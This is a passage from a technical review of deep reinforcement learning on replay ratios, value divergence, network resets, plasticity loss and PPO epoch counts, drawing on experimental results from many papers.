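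The choice of optimiser also affected the divergence. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients (the first moment) and another of their squares (the second moment), and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of its steps. Hussing and colleagues replaced it during priming with optimisers that use only one of the two averages. The divergence almost disappeared with gradient descent plus momentum, which uses the first moment, but was even larger than Adam's with RMSProp, which uses the second. They call this preliminary evidence that the second moment contributes to the divergence. They also acknowledge that Q-values can converge extremely slowly without an optimiser like Adam. The momentum version may therefore have looked stable because its values had moved less in the same number of updates.

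Nikishin and colleagues had found that clearing Adam's averages during ordinary DrQ training, while keeping the weights, made almost no difference. The two results are compatible. Adam's averages may help drive the values up, but once the values have risen, the damage is in the weights, and clearing the averages doesn't repair it.

### Unit-length features

If large values do the damage, an agent whose critic cannot easily produce them should survive priming. Hussing and colleagues changed one line of the critic's code so that the last hidden layer's output φ always has length one before it reaches the final weights w:

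$$Q(s,a)=w^\top\frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert_2}$$

They call this output feature normalisation, or OFN. No Q-value can now exceed the length of w, so the final layer alone sets the scale. In an ordinary ReLU network with three layers and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies every Q-value by eight. With OFN it multiplies them by two. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers also changes. Writing u for the normalised features, it is

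$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \phi}=\frac{1}{\lVert\phi\rVert_2}\left(w-(w^\top u)\,u\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of the gradient that would only make φ longer, and the factor in front shrinks the rest as φ gets longer. That factor becomes large when φ is very short. Hussing and colleagues note this as a theoretical gap, but it caused no problems in their experiments.

After 100,000 priming updates, the agent with OFN began to learn immediately and came close to the returns of an unprimed SAC agent. Its Q-values never diverged and settled at about a tenth of the undiscounted return, which is the right scale for this task. Since the priming data and the number of updates were unchanged, the result is strong evidence that value divergence stopped the ordinary agent from learning.

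Hussing and colleagues then compared OFN with standard SAC on 15 Control Suite tasks, with 500,000 steps per task, ten seeds, and replay ratios of 8 and 32. At both ratios, OFN clearly outperformed SAC without resets on the mean, median and interquartile mean. OFN at a ratio of 8 matched SAC with full resets at a ratio of 32 on the mean and interquartile mean, using a quarter of the updates.

OFN did slightly worse at 32 updates per environment step than at 8, which suggests that divergence was not the only harm from extra updates. Resetting only the actor, which OFN leaves unchanged, recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance. Combining OFN with resets of both networks gave the best mean and interquartile mean. On hopper-hop, SAC with resets outperformed OFN. Hussing and colleagues suspected that the value estimates were too cautious, because SAC always uses the lower of its two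 critics' estimates. With a single critic, OFN did better on hopper-hop than SAC with resets, but learning became unstable on some other tasks.

OFN helped most on the simulated dog tasks. Without OFN, SAC did no better than a random policy on these tasks, even with resets and 32 updates per step. With OFN, it learned well at one update per step, and at eight updates per step with resets it matched TD-MPC2, a strong agent that plans with a learned model of the environment. Divergence can therefore prevent learning altogether on these tasks, even without heavy data reuse.

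### Is a diverged critic overfitted?

Hussing and colleagues argue against overfitting as the explanation because the critic has large errors on its own training data. Besides the inflated values after priming, they point to ordinary training on humanoid-run with a replay ratio of 32, where the critic's training loss also became very large. They write that this "does not align with our common understanding of overfitting". It also casts doubt on whether the rival diagnosis, a large error on held-out transitions, fully explains why high replay ratios fail.

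The argument describes the end state well, but poor generalisation can still be the initial cause. If the critic overestimates the value of an unseen action, bootstrapping carries the error into the targets for stored transitions, and training on those targets then trains the critic to reproduce the error. A failure to generalise can therefore become an error on the training set, and the experiment that kept the policy near seen actions suggests that this happened.

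Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, follow up this idea and call the problem misgeneralisation. They separate it from overfitting because the critic has to predict values under a different distribution of actions, where overfitting concerns new samples from the same distribution. A linear model shows why the difference matters. If the features are fixed, Q-learning is certain to be stable when the following matrix is positive definite:

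$$\sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P\Pi)=\sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P\Pi_i)+\gamma\sum_i D_iP(\Pi_i-\Pi)$$

D_i holds how often past policy i visited each state and action, P holds the transition probabilities, and Π_i and Π represent the past and current policies. The last term is zero if the current policy is the one that collected the data. Otherwise it can have either sign, and the guarantee no longer holds. During priming, Π can change over many thousands of updates while the data stay fixed. Deep networks also change their features as they train, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

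Voelcker and colleagues measured the critic's error on the dog-walk task. They used TD3, a relative of SAC with a deterministic policy, and a critic built to prevent outright divergence. They held back 5% of the transitions for validation. They also returned the simulator to each held-back state, took the current policy's preferred action, and recorded the true outcome. The critic's error was lowest on the training data, higher on the held-back transitions, and higher again on the current policy's actions. The first increase reflects some ordinary overfitting, and the second comes from the change of actions. This comparison used a replay ratio of 1. In separate runs at ratios of 1, 8 and 16, the Q-values became more inflated as the ratio rose, and severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

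Extra data can also help distinguish the two explanations, because more samples of the same kind should cure overfitting, whereas correcting misgeneralisation should require samples of the current policy's actions. Voelcker and colleagues trained a model of the environment and used it to replace 5% of each minibatch with simulated outcomes of such actions. This was enough for stable learning at a replay ratio of 8 without resets. SynthER, an earlier method that adds generated transitions to the buffer, did not solve the problem in their comparison.

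On this evidence, the original overfitting account needs revising for SAC-style agents. The Control Suite's physics is deterministic, so the stored rewards contain no noise to memorise, yet value estimates still explode. Overtraining on little data harms the agent by inflating its estimates for actions it has not tried. The survey by Klein and colleagues describes a similar shift in the wider literature, from early overfitting as the explanation towards measurable mechanisms such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank.

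### How close priming comes to ordinary training

The milder priming experiments don't use an extreme number of updates. An agent with a replay ratio of 32 makes 32,000 updates while it collects 1,000 transitions, more than the 25,000 in the mildest condition of the replication. The experiments are artificial in that a primed agent has to wait until priming ends before it can try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates.

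Priming can therefore show that repeated updates on fixed data are enough to make values explode, but not how often this happens when data keep arriving, or how much of the loss at a replay ratio of 8 it accounts for. Priming also places all the damage at the start of training by design. Hussing and colleagues trained five humanoid-run agents at a replay ratio of 32, and their values diverged at arbitrary times, which fits poorly with the idea that early data are especially harmful. They suspect that the amount of experience matters less than how well it covers the possible states and actions. High ratios did almost no harm on some tasks, while on others the values diverged at a ratio of 1, mostly where early rewards were small and uninformative.

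Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied divergence while agents collected data normally. They did 612 runs of SAC and TD3 across five MuJoCo tasks, at replay ratios from 2 to 16, and counted a run as diverged once its average Q-value exceeded 1 million or its critic loss exceeded 100 million. At a ratio of 4, 31 of 64 SAC runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant diverged within 80,000 steps, although the runs within each task differed only in their random seeds. The runs whose Q-values had grown fastest by step 15,000 were the most likely to diverge, while the share of dormant units at that step did not predict divergence.

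On HalfCheetah at a ratio of 16, by contrast, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet its Q-values stayed in the hundreds and returns kept rising. This supports Hussing and colleagues' emphasis on Q-values rather than the state of the features. But dormancy may still have hurt performance. In six paired comparisons on this task, agents with periodic critic resets always finished ahead of agents without them, even though none of the agents without resets had diverged.

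To study divergence closely, Bu and colleagues had to provoke it with networks that were 2,048 units wide, eight times the usual width, and had no normalisation. With the standard 256 units and minibatches of 256, Q-values on Walker2d stayed bounded for 40,000 steps even at a ratio of 16. Preventing divergence did not guarantee higher returns. In 32 pairs of Walker2d runs at a ratio of 4, layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, cut the number of diverged runs from 17 to 0, but the median return was lower.

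### Offline training followed by online training

In practice, agents also train for a long time on fixed data in offline-to-online reinforcement learning, where they first learn from a stored dataset and then improve by acting in the environment. The first phase resembles priming, but it uses far more data and usually an algorithm that guards against actions absent from the dataset.

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, varied how long agents trained offline before training online. They used IQL, an offline method whose targets use only actions from the dataset, on a task where a simulated ant has to find its way through a maze. The agents made 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 million offline updates, with 20 seeds in all conditions. Their offline scores were similar because performance had nearly levelled off by 0.25 million updates.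 However, the longer the agents trained offline, the less they improved online, and after 1 or 2 million offline updates they hardly improved at all.

As a sign of plasticity, Huang and colleagues tracked the fraction of active units in the policy network. For one layer with H units it is

$$\Phi=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{n=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\big(h_n(s)>0\big)\right]$$

where h_n(s) is the input to unit n before the ReLU. The fraction kept falling after the offline score had levelled off, and agents with a higher fraction gained more online. That is only a correlation, since the offline budget may affect both. The measure is also ambiguous. It falls if units die, but also if each healthy unit comes to respond to fewer states, and, like counts of dormant units, it does not flag units that are always active.

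Their intervention gives better evidence. They trained a newly initialised policy network to imitate the old policy's actions (distillation), then used it for the online phase. In the full method, REFIT, a random half of the new network's units stay frozen during distillation, so they are still untrained when online training begins. The critic carries over unchanged. The table gives normalised scores after online training, averaged over five seeds.

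| Policy network at the start of online training | Total, six tasks | HalfCheetah, random data | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 362.0 | 13.8 | 76.2 |
| New network, no distillation | 401.6 | 38.6 | 71.2 |
| New network, distilled | 445.4 | 45.7 | 83.5 |
| New network, distilled with half its units frozen (REFIT) | 471.7 | 46.3 | 86.6 |

The third row is the most informative because distillation, like the buffer transplant, keeps the data and replaces the network, but also comes close to keeping the behaviour. The distilled policy starts out acting much like the old one and has the same critic, yet it goes on to learn more, so something in the old policy's weights must have limited its learning. IQL's targets avoid unseen actions, so the kind of divergence seen in priming is an unlikely cause. The new network could also learn more because it resets how randomly the policy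 acts, and so explores more. To test this, Huang and colleagues copied the old policy's randomness into the REFIT network, and the total over four tasks fell only from 272.1 to 267.7.

Using a new network without distillation raised the total score by 39.6 points, but 24.8 of those points came from HalfCheetah with random data, where the old policy had little worth keeping. The score fell on the medium maze.

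Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that pre-trained weights can be more useful than fresh ones. They tested 63 combinations of dataset and offline method, with ten seeds each. In 32 of them, the pre-trained policy was clearly better than the dataset, and methods that stayed close to this policy performed best in 24 of those. In another 23, the policy was clearly worse than the dataset, and replaying the offline data mattered most. Resetting the network as well gave a better result than replay alone in only 13 of these 23, so lost plasticity is at most a frequent problem after offline training, even where the old policy is of little use.

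In one representative case where the policy was worse than the data and the agent trained online without replaying the offline data, the critic's TD loss on that data rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and its Q-values diverged. In a representative case where the policy was better than the data, the loss peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge.

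## Raising the replay ratio, with and without resets

Researchers measure how much harm extra updates do in ordinary training, where new data keep arriving, by fixing the number of environment steps and varying the replay ratio. Many also test periodic resets, which let agents use much higher ratios.

### How a reset works

Nikishin and colleagues reinitialise some or all of an agent's layers at regular intervals, keep the replay buffer, and resume normal training without extra updates for the new layers. The reset settings differ between agents.

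| Agent | Layers reinitialised | Interval in steps | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | Everything collected |
| DrQ, Control Suite from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | Latest 100,000 transitions |
| SAC, Control Suite from body states | All | 200,000 | Everything collected |

SAC and DrQ also need new target networks, because the old ones would pass the old critic's estimates on to the new critic.

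The best number of layers to reset seems to depend on how hard it is to learn useful features. Resetting SPR's whole network noticeably lowered its scores, and resetting the last two layers was slightly worse than resetting only the last. For DrQ, resetting three layers was slightly better than resetting one. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that much of an Atari agent's knowledge is in its features, while SAC receives the body's positions and speeds directly and can quickly relearn the rest.

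Right after a full reset the policy is close to random, so returns drop sharply. They recover because the buffer still holds data from earlier policies, including the best ones. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. On cheetah-run, with 32 updates per step, SAC returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps after a reset. This recovery takes little new data but a lot of computation, since 3,000 steps at this ratio mean 96,000 updates.

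Nikishin and colleagues tried other variants with DrQ. Reinitialising the layers to the same random weights they had at the start of training worked just as well as drawing new ones, so the benefit did not come from replacing a bad initialisation. Reinitialising each weight with a probability of one half was no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes worse. Resetting the critic had a larger effect than resetting any other single network, but resetting all of them was the most reliable. The first reset usually brought most of the benefit, and on some tasks it was enough. They recommend three to ten resets per run.

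### SAC and SPR at different replay ratios

Nikishin and colleagues tested SAC on ten Control Suite tasks, with a million steps per task and ten seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean of the returns.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 | −20% |
| 9 | 459 | 628 | +37% |
| 32 | 301 | 651 | +116% |
| 128 | 149 | 584 | +292% |
| 256 | 39 | 520 | 13 times as high |

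Without resets, SAC did best at its standard replay ratio of 1, and every increase made it worse. The gain of more than 100% from resets at a ratio of 32 is therefore relative to an agent that the extra updates had made worse. Compared with the best agent without resets, the gain is 30% and takes 32 times as many updates. The agent with resets achieves most of that gain at a ratio of 9, and the confidence intervals at 9 and 32 overlap almost completely. Its returns fall at ratios above 32, so extra updates still become harmful with resets, but at a higher ratio.

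At a replay ratio of 1, resets appear to hurt performance, although the intervals overlap here too. A likely reason is that resetting every 200,000 steps gives the new networks only 200,000 updates before the next reset, compared with 6.4 million at a ratio of 32.

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On cheetah-run, SAC learned reliably at a replay ratio of 32 without resets, so adding them brought no major benefit, and they caused temporary drops in performance. On hopper-hop and humanoid-run, agents recovered after each reset and then surpassed their earlier performance.

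On Atari 100k, resets raised SPR's interquartile mean by 26%, from 0.380 to 0.478, with 20 seeds per game and the best settings for each version. The ordinary mean rose by 58%, from 0.578 to 0.911, because a few games improved greatly, such as Demon Attack, where the score rose from 1,292 to 2,778. Other games got worse, including Battle Zone, where the score fell from 10,874 to 8,821. The benefit again grew with the replay ratio and exceeded 40% at four updates per step. Doubling the amount of data gave the same pattern, so the benchmark's small data budget does not explain it.

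Resets also changed how well agents coped with longer targets. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it turns to the network's estimate:

$$y=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+n},a_{t+n})$$

A larger n reduces the influence of the network's own errors but adds randomness from more rewards and actions. Nikishin and colleagues expected agents to overfit more to these noisier targets, and so to gain more from resets. For SAC at a ratio of 9, resets improved the result by 37% with n = 1, 59% with n = 3 and 52% with n = 5. For SPR, resets made no difference with n = 3 and improved the result by up to 40% with n = 20.

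This is some of the better evidence for ordinary overfitting. Longer targets depend less on the network's estimates, so they should have reduced the need for resets if runaway bootstrapping were the only problem. But the gain for SAC did not rise steadily with n, and its confidence intervals are wide. Longer targets also contain more actions by older policies, which complicates the comparison.

### Counting the interval in updates

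If damage builds up with every update, an agent with a higher replay ratio needs more frequent resets. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (D'Oro, Schwarzer et al., 2023) therefore ties the interval between resets to the number of updates. With K updates between resets and a replay ratio of R, the agent resets every K/R environment steps.

The software library nnabla-rl implements their SAC variant, SR-SAC, with a default K of 2.56 million updates. This resets the agent every 80,000 steps at a ratio of 32 and every 20,000 steps at 128. At a ratio of 1, a run of a million steps ends before the first reset, which avoids the loss in performance that Nikishin and colleagues saw at that ratio.

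D'Oro and colleagues explain the rule by arguing that updates gradually reduce a network's ability to learn and generalise, known as plasticity. At a high ratio, the network loses this ability before the agent has collected enough data, and more frequent resets restore it. The method let them train with an order of magnitude more updates than usual and improved results on Atari 100k and the Control Suite. Later papers, such as *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), which introduced the agent BRO, use SR-SAC at a ratio of 32 as a baseline. The Atari version, SR-SPR, uses ratios up to 16, eight times SPR's default.

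Adding more updates has limits. An agent that makes 100 updates between steps is close to learning offline, but D'Oro (2023) reports that it can make only some of its updates in a separate offline phase. Even a very small amount of new data makes a difference. This is consistent with the priming experiments, where overestimates of untried actions built up.

*SPEQ* (2025) uses offline phases to save computation. Its SAC agent makes one update per step, but periodically stops acting and trains only its Q-networks on the fixed buffer. The policy does not change during these phases, so it cannot shift towards actions whose values the Q-networks start to overestimate.

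A different approach is to vary the replay ratio during training. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents learning from images are most at risk of severe plasticity loss early in training. Its method adjusts the ratio based on the critic's measured plasticity, so the agent reuses data more heavily later. This gave better results than a fixed ratio, which suggests that no single value is right for a whole run.

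### BBF: partial resets in a larger network

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) developed SR-SPR into BBF, an agent with a much larger network. BBF fully reinitialises its final layers and moves the weights of its convolutional layers, which process the image, halfway towards new random values. SR-SPR moves them 20% of the way, so BBF keeps some of what it has learned about images, but less than SR-SPR does.

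BBF also changes its targets after each reset. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of steps n in its n-step targets falls from 10 to 3, and the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. Long n-step targets spread reward information quickly while the new layers are still poorly trained, and the low discount factor makes the first predictions easier by giving distant rewards little weight. As the value estimates improve, the targets depend on them more and give distant rewards more weight. BBF also uses weight decay to reduce overfitting.

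According to the technology news site Synced (2023), BBF performed twice as well as SR-SPR on Atari 100k with nearly the same compute. Its interquartile mean at a replay ratio of 8 was 1.045, slightly above human level. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) reached 1.088 with a variant based on SAC that makes only two updates per step. BBF's success is therefore weak evidence about the value of a high ratio on its own, since the network, the targets and the resets all changed together.

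### What resets cost

Reinitialising a few layers takes almost no computation, but the agent then needs more computation to relearn and performs badly in the meantime. In a simulator this hardly matters as long as the last reset comes well before the end of training. On a physical robot, a policy that suddenly acts at random can be dangerous. Hussing writes in a PhD thesis that restarting training is infeasible in many real-world applications. Nikishin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training the new networks offline before they take over, or blending their actions with those of the old agent for a while.

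The method also requires a large store of past data. PPO discards each batch, so it has no data for retraining a new network. Igl and colleagues avoided this problem for on-policy agents by distilling the old network into the new one, so the old network must remain a good teacher.

A high replay ratio slows training because updates must run one after another. Making 32 times as many updates takes far longer even on a powerful computer, whereas most of the extra work for a larger network can run in parallel. Whether a high ratio is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect more data compared with doing more computation.

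### Predicting the best ratio

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, put numbers on this trade-off. They trained SAC, BRO and PQL, an agent for massively parallel simulation, on 12 tasks from three suites. For a given target return, the number of environment steps D that an agent needs falls with the replay ratio σ as follows:

$$D(\sigma)\approx D_{\min}+\left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

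D_min is the amount of data that the task requires however many updates the agent makes. The constants β and α come from fitting the curve to small runs. The required computation is

$$C(\sigma)\approx 10\,N\,B(\sigma)\,\sigma\,D(\sigma)$$

where N is the number of weights, B is the best minibatch size for that ratio, and the factor of 10 covers the forward and backward passes of each update. The best minibatch size and the best learning rate η both shrink as the ratio grows:

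$$B^*(\sigma)\approx\left(\frac{\beta_B}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_B},\qquad \eta^*(\sigma)\approx\left(\frac{\beta_\eta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_\eta}$$

As an example with invented constants, suppose D_min is 200,000 steps, the second term is 400,000 steps at a replay ratio of 1, and α and α_B are both 0.5.

| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Updates | Minibatch size | Samples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
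| 1 | 600,000 | 0.6 million | 256 | 154 million |
| 4 | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 128 | 205 million |
| 16 | 300,000 | 4.8 million | 64 | 307 million |
| 64 | 250,000 | 16 million | 32 | 512 million |

Raising the replay ratio from 1 to 4 saves 200,000 steps and takes a third more computation. Raising it from 16 to 64 saves only 50,000 steps and takes two thirds more. The number of updates grows faster than the computation, so the last row would also take much longer to run.

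To choose a ratio, Rybkin and colleagues combine both costs into a budget F = C + δD, where δ is the price of one step of data in units of computation. The ratio that gives the highest return for a budget F₀ again follows a power law:

$$\sigma^*(F_0)\approx\left(\frac{\beta_\sigma}{F_0}\right)^{\alpha_\sigma}$$

They fitted this law without the two largest budgets, and it still predicted good ratios for them. On the OpenAI Gym tasks, the data law also held for ratios outside the fitted range. The tested ratios span only a factor of about 16, so the curves may not hold at 128 or 256, where SAC without resets hardly learns.

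Rybkin and colleagues attribute part of the harm from reusing data to overfitting, which a smaller minibatch should reduce because the agent then draws each transition less often. At a fixed replay ratio, smaller minibatches substantially reduced overfitting on several tasks. They attribute the rest of the harm to a loss of plasticity, which they link to large weights. Higher learning rates produced larger weights, so a lower rate should compensate for more updates. The evidence for plasticity loss is weaker because they measured the size of the weights and not the network's ability to learn something new.

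Much of the harm in older sweeps may come from unsuitable settings. Researchers commonly tune an agent at one replay ratio and keep the same minibatch size and learning rate at all the others. Nikishin and colleagues also used default settings throughout. Rybkin and colleagues found that their fitted minibatch sizes and learning rates for SAC gave better results than this practice, and that the advantage grew with the ratio. They did not study how reset frequency or weight decay should change with the ratio.

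*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the network as well as the replay ratio. The critic was 256 to 4,096 units wide, minibatches held 4 to 4,096 transitions, and the ratio ranged from 1 to 8. On a task where a simulated humanoid crawls, larger minibatches generally lowered the TD error on the training data at every width. In networks with 256 or 512 units, though, the error on held-out transitions stopped improving or got worse as minibatches grew. Wider networks could use larger minibatches without this problem, and had lower errors on both sets.

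Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting and trace it to the bootstrapped targets. A small network has to use the same features for many different states, so fitting some transitions well changes its estimates for others, and those estimates then enter the next targets. The problem does not look like memorisation, which should be worse in a larger network.

They tested the idea with a passive critic, a second network that learns to predict the main critic's targets but has no influence on them. When the main critic was small, the passive critic had a high held-out error even when it was four times as wide. When the main critic was large, a much smaller passive critic predicted its targets well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them. These tests used a replay ratio of 1, but at every width a higher ratio reduced the largest minibatch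 the agent could safely use. Apparent overfitting at high ratios may therefore be largely a problem with the targets.

### Does a successful reset mean that plasticity was lost?

A full reset removes everything stored in the weights, including memorised noise, inflated Q-values, dead units, overly large weights and a policy that keeps choosing poor actions. Researchers often infer from the success of resets that the old network had lost its plasticity, but a rapid recovery cannot show which of these faults had limited the old agent. The buffer transplant has the same limitation.

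Resetting only the last layer of SPR improves its performance on Atari, even though this leaves any dead units in the other four layers in place. The benefit therefore cannot come directly from replacing those units. They might still recover later, since a new last layer changes the gradients that reach the layers below.

Nikishin and colleagues describe a DrQ run that fits a loss of plasticity better. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart, with a reward only for success. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. Without them, it made no progress, although it had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded episodes. Its critic had apparently settled on a useless solution by training mostly on its own outputs, and a few real rewards were not enough to change that. The agent failed to learn from good data, but a collapse of bootstrapping may have caused the failure.

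Other results point towards overfitting, at least on Atari. At high replay ratios and with long targets, SPR had a low training loss and large weights, and resets raised its TD error while improving its scores. The diverged SAC critics described earlier, by contrast, had large errors on their own training data. The two benchmarks may therefore involve different failures that resets can both fix.

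If overfitting were the main cause, standard regularisation should also help. On the Control Suite, however, weight decay lowered SAC's interquartile mean from 501 to 412 and dropout lowered it to 219, while resets raised it to 656. DrQ showed the same pattern. On Atari, Sokar and colleagues found weight decay about as good as periodic resets. Neither result is decisive, because weight decay also limits weight growth, which can reduce plasticity, and dropout makes the bootstrapped targets noisier.

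Whether an agent needs resets depends on its architecture. *SimBa* (2024) trained SAC with a normalised network at replay ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and performance rose with each increase even without resets. Resetting every 500,000 updates improved it further. BRO, which also uses a regularised network, failed to learn anything useful without resets at any of the tested ratios.

The most direct attempt to separate the explanations comes from Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC at ratios of 1, 4 and 8 on three Control Suite tasks, added random noise to the observations or actions, and compared resets, layer normalisation, both and neither. During training they regularly tested the critic's plasticity by adding random offsets between −1 and 1 to its current outputs and training it to fit the result.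 Plasticity is the share of the initial error that it can remove in a fixed number of updates:

$$P=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

The new targets are always close to the current outputs, so the initial error stays about the same throughout training. This makes tests of different checkpoints comparable even if the Q-values have grown.

On quadruped-run with strong observation noise and a replay ratio of 4, plain SAC's Q-values diverged and training did not recover. On humanoid-walk with the same noise, they did not diverge, and all four versions ended up with similar returns. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping Q-values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early, noisy samples. The low plasticity on quadruped-run may result from the divergence, since large targets damage a network.

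Layer normalisation mostly prevented values from diverging, but it allowed some loss of plasticity and, across the three tasks, did worse than resets under observation noise. With resets alone, the drop in plasticity after each reset became smaller until it almost disappeared. Combining the two methods did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, but not under action noise, and each setting had only five seeds. On walker-run, the easiest task, agents with more plastic critics had slightly lower returns, so loss of plasticity probably did not limit performance there.

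## Running more PPO epochs on each batch

The simplest way for PPO to learn more from a batch is to run more epochs before discarding it. Too many epochs can ruin an agent, but value divergence is less likely to be the cause than in SAC. PPO computes the critic's targets once per batch, so rising estimates cannot feed back into the targets until the next batch. The main dispute is whether extra epochs damage the policy network so badly that it can no longer learn, or only make it change too much in response to noisy data.

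### One epoch count for two networks

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five continuous-control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. They found that several passes over each batch were crucial for good performance. They also advised recomputing the advantages before every pass, because the critic has changed since the last one. They searched for good settings within the usual range, so their results barely show when extra epochs start to do harm.

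An epoch in PPO trains both the policy and the critic, but the best number of epochs may differ between them. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe et al., 2020) introduced PPG, an extension of PPO with separate policy and value networks and a separate epoch count for each. PPG also periodically trains an extra value output on the policy network, while keeping the policy's actions the same, so that the policy's features still benefit from learning to predict returns. PPG outperformed PPO on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games. One policy epoch was nearly always enough, while the value function benefited from reusing the data much more. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that PPO's usual three epochs on these games helped mainly by training the critic more.

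A small experiment in *Syllabus* (2024), a paper on a software library for choosing an agent's training tasks, also suggests that one value epoch can be too few. It combined PPG with a method that uses the critic's predictions to decide which game levels to replay. This combination did worse than choosing levels at random when each network trained for one epoch, but matched random choice when the number of value epochs was raised to three.

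### Extra epochs compared with older batches

Montenegro and colleagues measured how much harm extra epochs do. They started from published PPO settings for six MuJoCo tasks, except on Hopper, where they chose their own. They multiplied the number of epochs by 2, 4 and 8 and kept the other settings fixed. Agents trained for a million steps, or three million on Ant, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the average return at the end of training. On Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, returns are negative and values closer to zero are better.

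| Task | Tuned epochs | Return with tuned epochs | 2 times as many | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 20 | 2,430 | 2,510 | 682 | 392 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,530 | 2,790 | 1,190 | 415 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 4,330 | 4,500 | 4,840 | 3,940 |
| Ant | 10 | 3,640 | 3,610 | 2,740 | 1,890 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 322 | 340 | 309 | 256 |
| Reacher | 5 | −4.35 | −4.70 | −6.76 | −7.97 |

Doubling the number of epochs clearly hurt performance only on Reacher. On the other five tasks, the confidence intervals overlap. Quadrupling the epochs reduced the return by 72% on Walker2d and 53% on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, even 160 epochs per batch reduced it by only 9%, which is well within the noise.

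The tasks' settings differ, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ so much. Learning rate alone does not seem to explain it. HalfCheetah, which held up better than Ant, had a low learning rate, but Ant's was slightly lower, and Ant lost almost half its return at eight times the epochs. Swimmer had the highest learning rate and lost only a fifth. It also had the largest batches, with 4,096 steps compared with 512 on most of the other tasks.

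On HalfCheetah and Ant, agents trained with many extra epochs learned faster than the tuned agent at first, but later became unstable or got worse. A short run could therefore make a harmful setting look like an improvement.

Montenegro and colleagues also tried making the extra updates on a window of the most recent batches, with each minibatch containing an equal share of every batch in the window. They tested two versions, which differ in the denominator of the clipping ratio. One uses the action's probability under the policy that collected the sample, and the other uses its average probability under all the policies in the window. With a window of four batches and the usual minibatch size, both versions make as many policy updates as PPO with four times the epochs.

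| Task | Tuned PPO | 4 times the epochs | Window of 4, collecting policy | Window of 4, average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,430 | 682 | 3,740 | 3,230 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 3,220 | 3,110 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,960 | 6,170 |
| Ant | 3,640 | 2,740 | 3,840 | 3,930 |
| Swimmer | 322 | 309 | 339 | 347 |
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.25 | −3.99 |

Both versions had a higher average return than tuned PPO on all six tasks, although several of the differences were within the noise. Therefore, the number of policy updates alone does not explain the collapse.

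A window of eight was too long for Hopper, where returns dropped to about 2,100. With that window, each minibatch of 64 held only eight fresh transitions, and the agent made 2,560 updates per round instead of 320. When Montenegro and colleagues kept the number of updates at 320 by enlarging the minibatches, Hopper's return was 2,750 with one version and 2,910 with the other.

However, older batches could not replace new data. In another test, agents collected a fraction of the usual steps per round and filled the rest of the batch from the window. With an eighth as much new data per round, the version that divides by the collecting policy's probability scored 686 on Walker2d and 438 on Hopper, not much better than PPO with eight times the epochs.

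### Did the extra epochs harm the policy or the critic?

Montenegro and colleagues conclude that the window helps because of the additional data, not just the additional updates. The comparison with extra epochs is not entirely fair, though, because adding epochs also changes how the critic trains. In PPO, every minibatch updates both networks, so with four times the epochs, the critic makes four times as many passes over each batch. In the window versions, the critic trains only on the newest batch. It makes as many updates as with extra epochs, but each uses only a quarter of a minibatch, so it passes over each transition no more often than in tuned PPO.

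The collapse could therefore come from a critic that overfits its batch and then produces poor advantages for the next one, which the policy learns from. The comparison with enlarged minibatches avoids this problem because the critic trains exactly as in tuned PPO. In that comparison, a window of four with the average policy still had the higher mean on all six tasks, including 3,810 on Walker2d and 5,780 on HalfCheetah. So older data do help the policy, but this result doesn't explain why extra epochs hurt.

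An additional experiment on three of the tasks partly answers this. Montenegro and colleagues trained the critic, as well as the policy, on the whole window. While a transition is in the window, both networks train on it as many times as they would with extra epochs, but over several rounds. The window results below use the collecting policy's probabilities.

| Task | Multiple | Extra epochs | Window, critic on newest batch | Window, critic on all batches |
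|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 1,190 | 3,220 | 2,540 |
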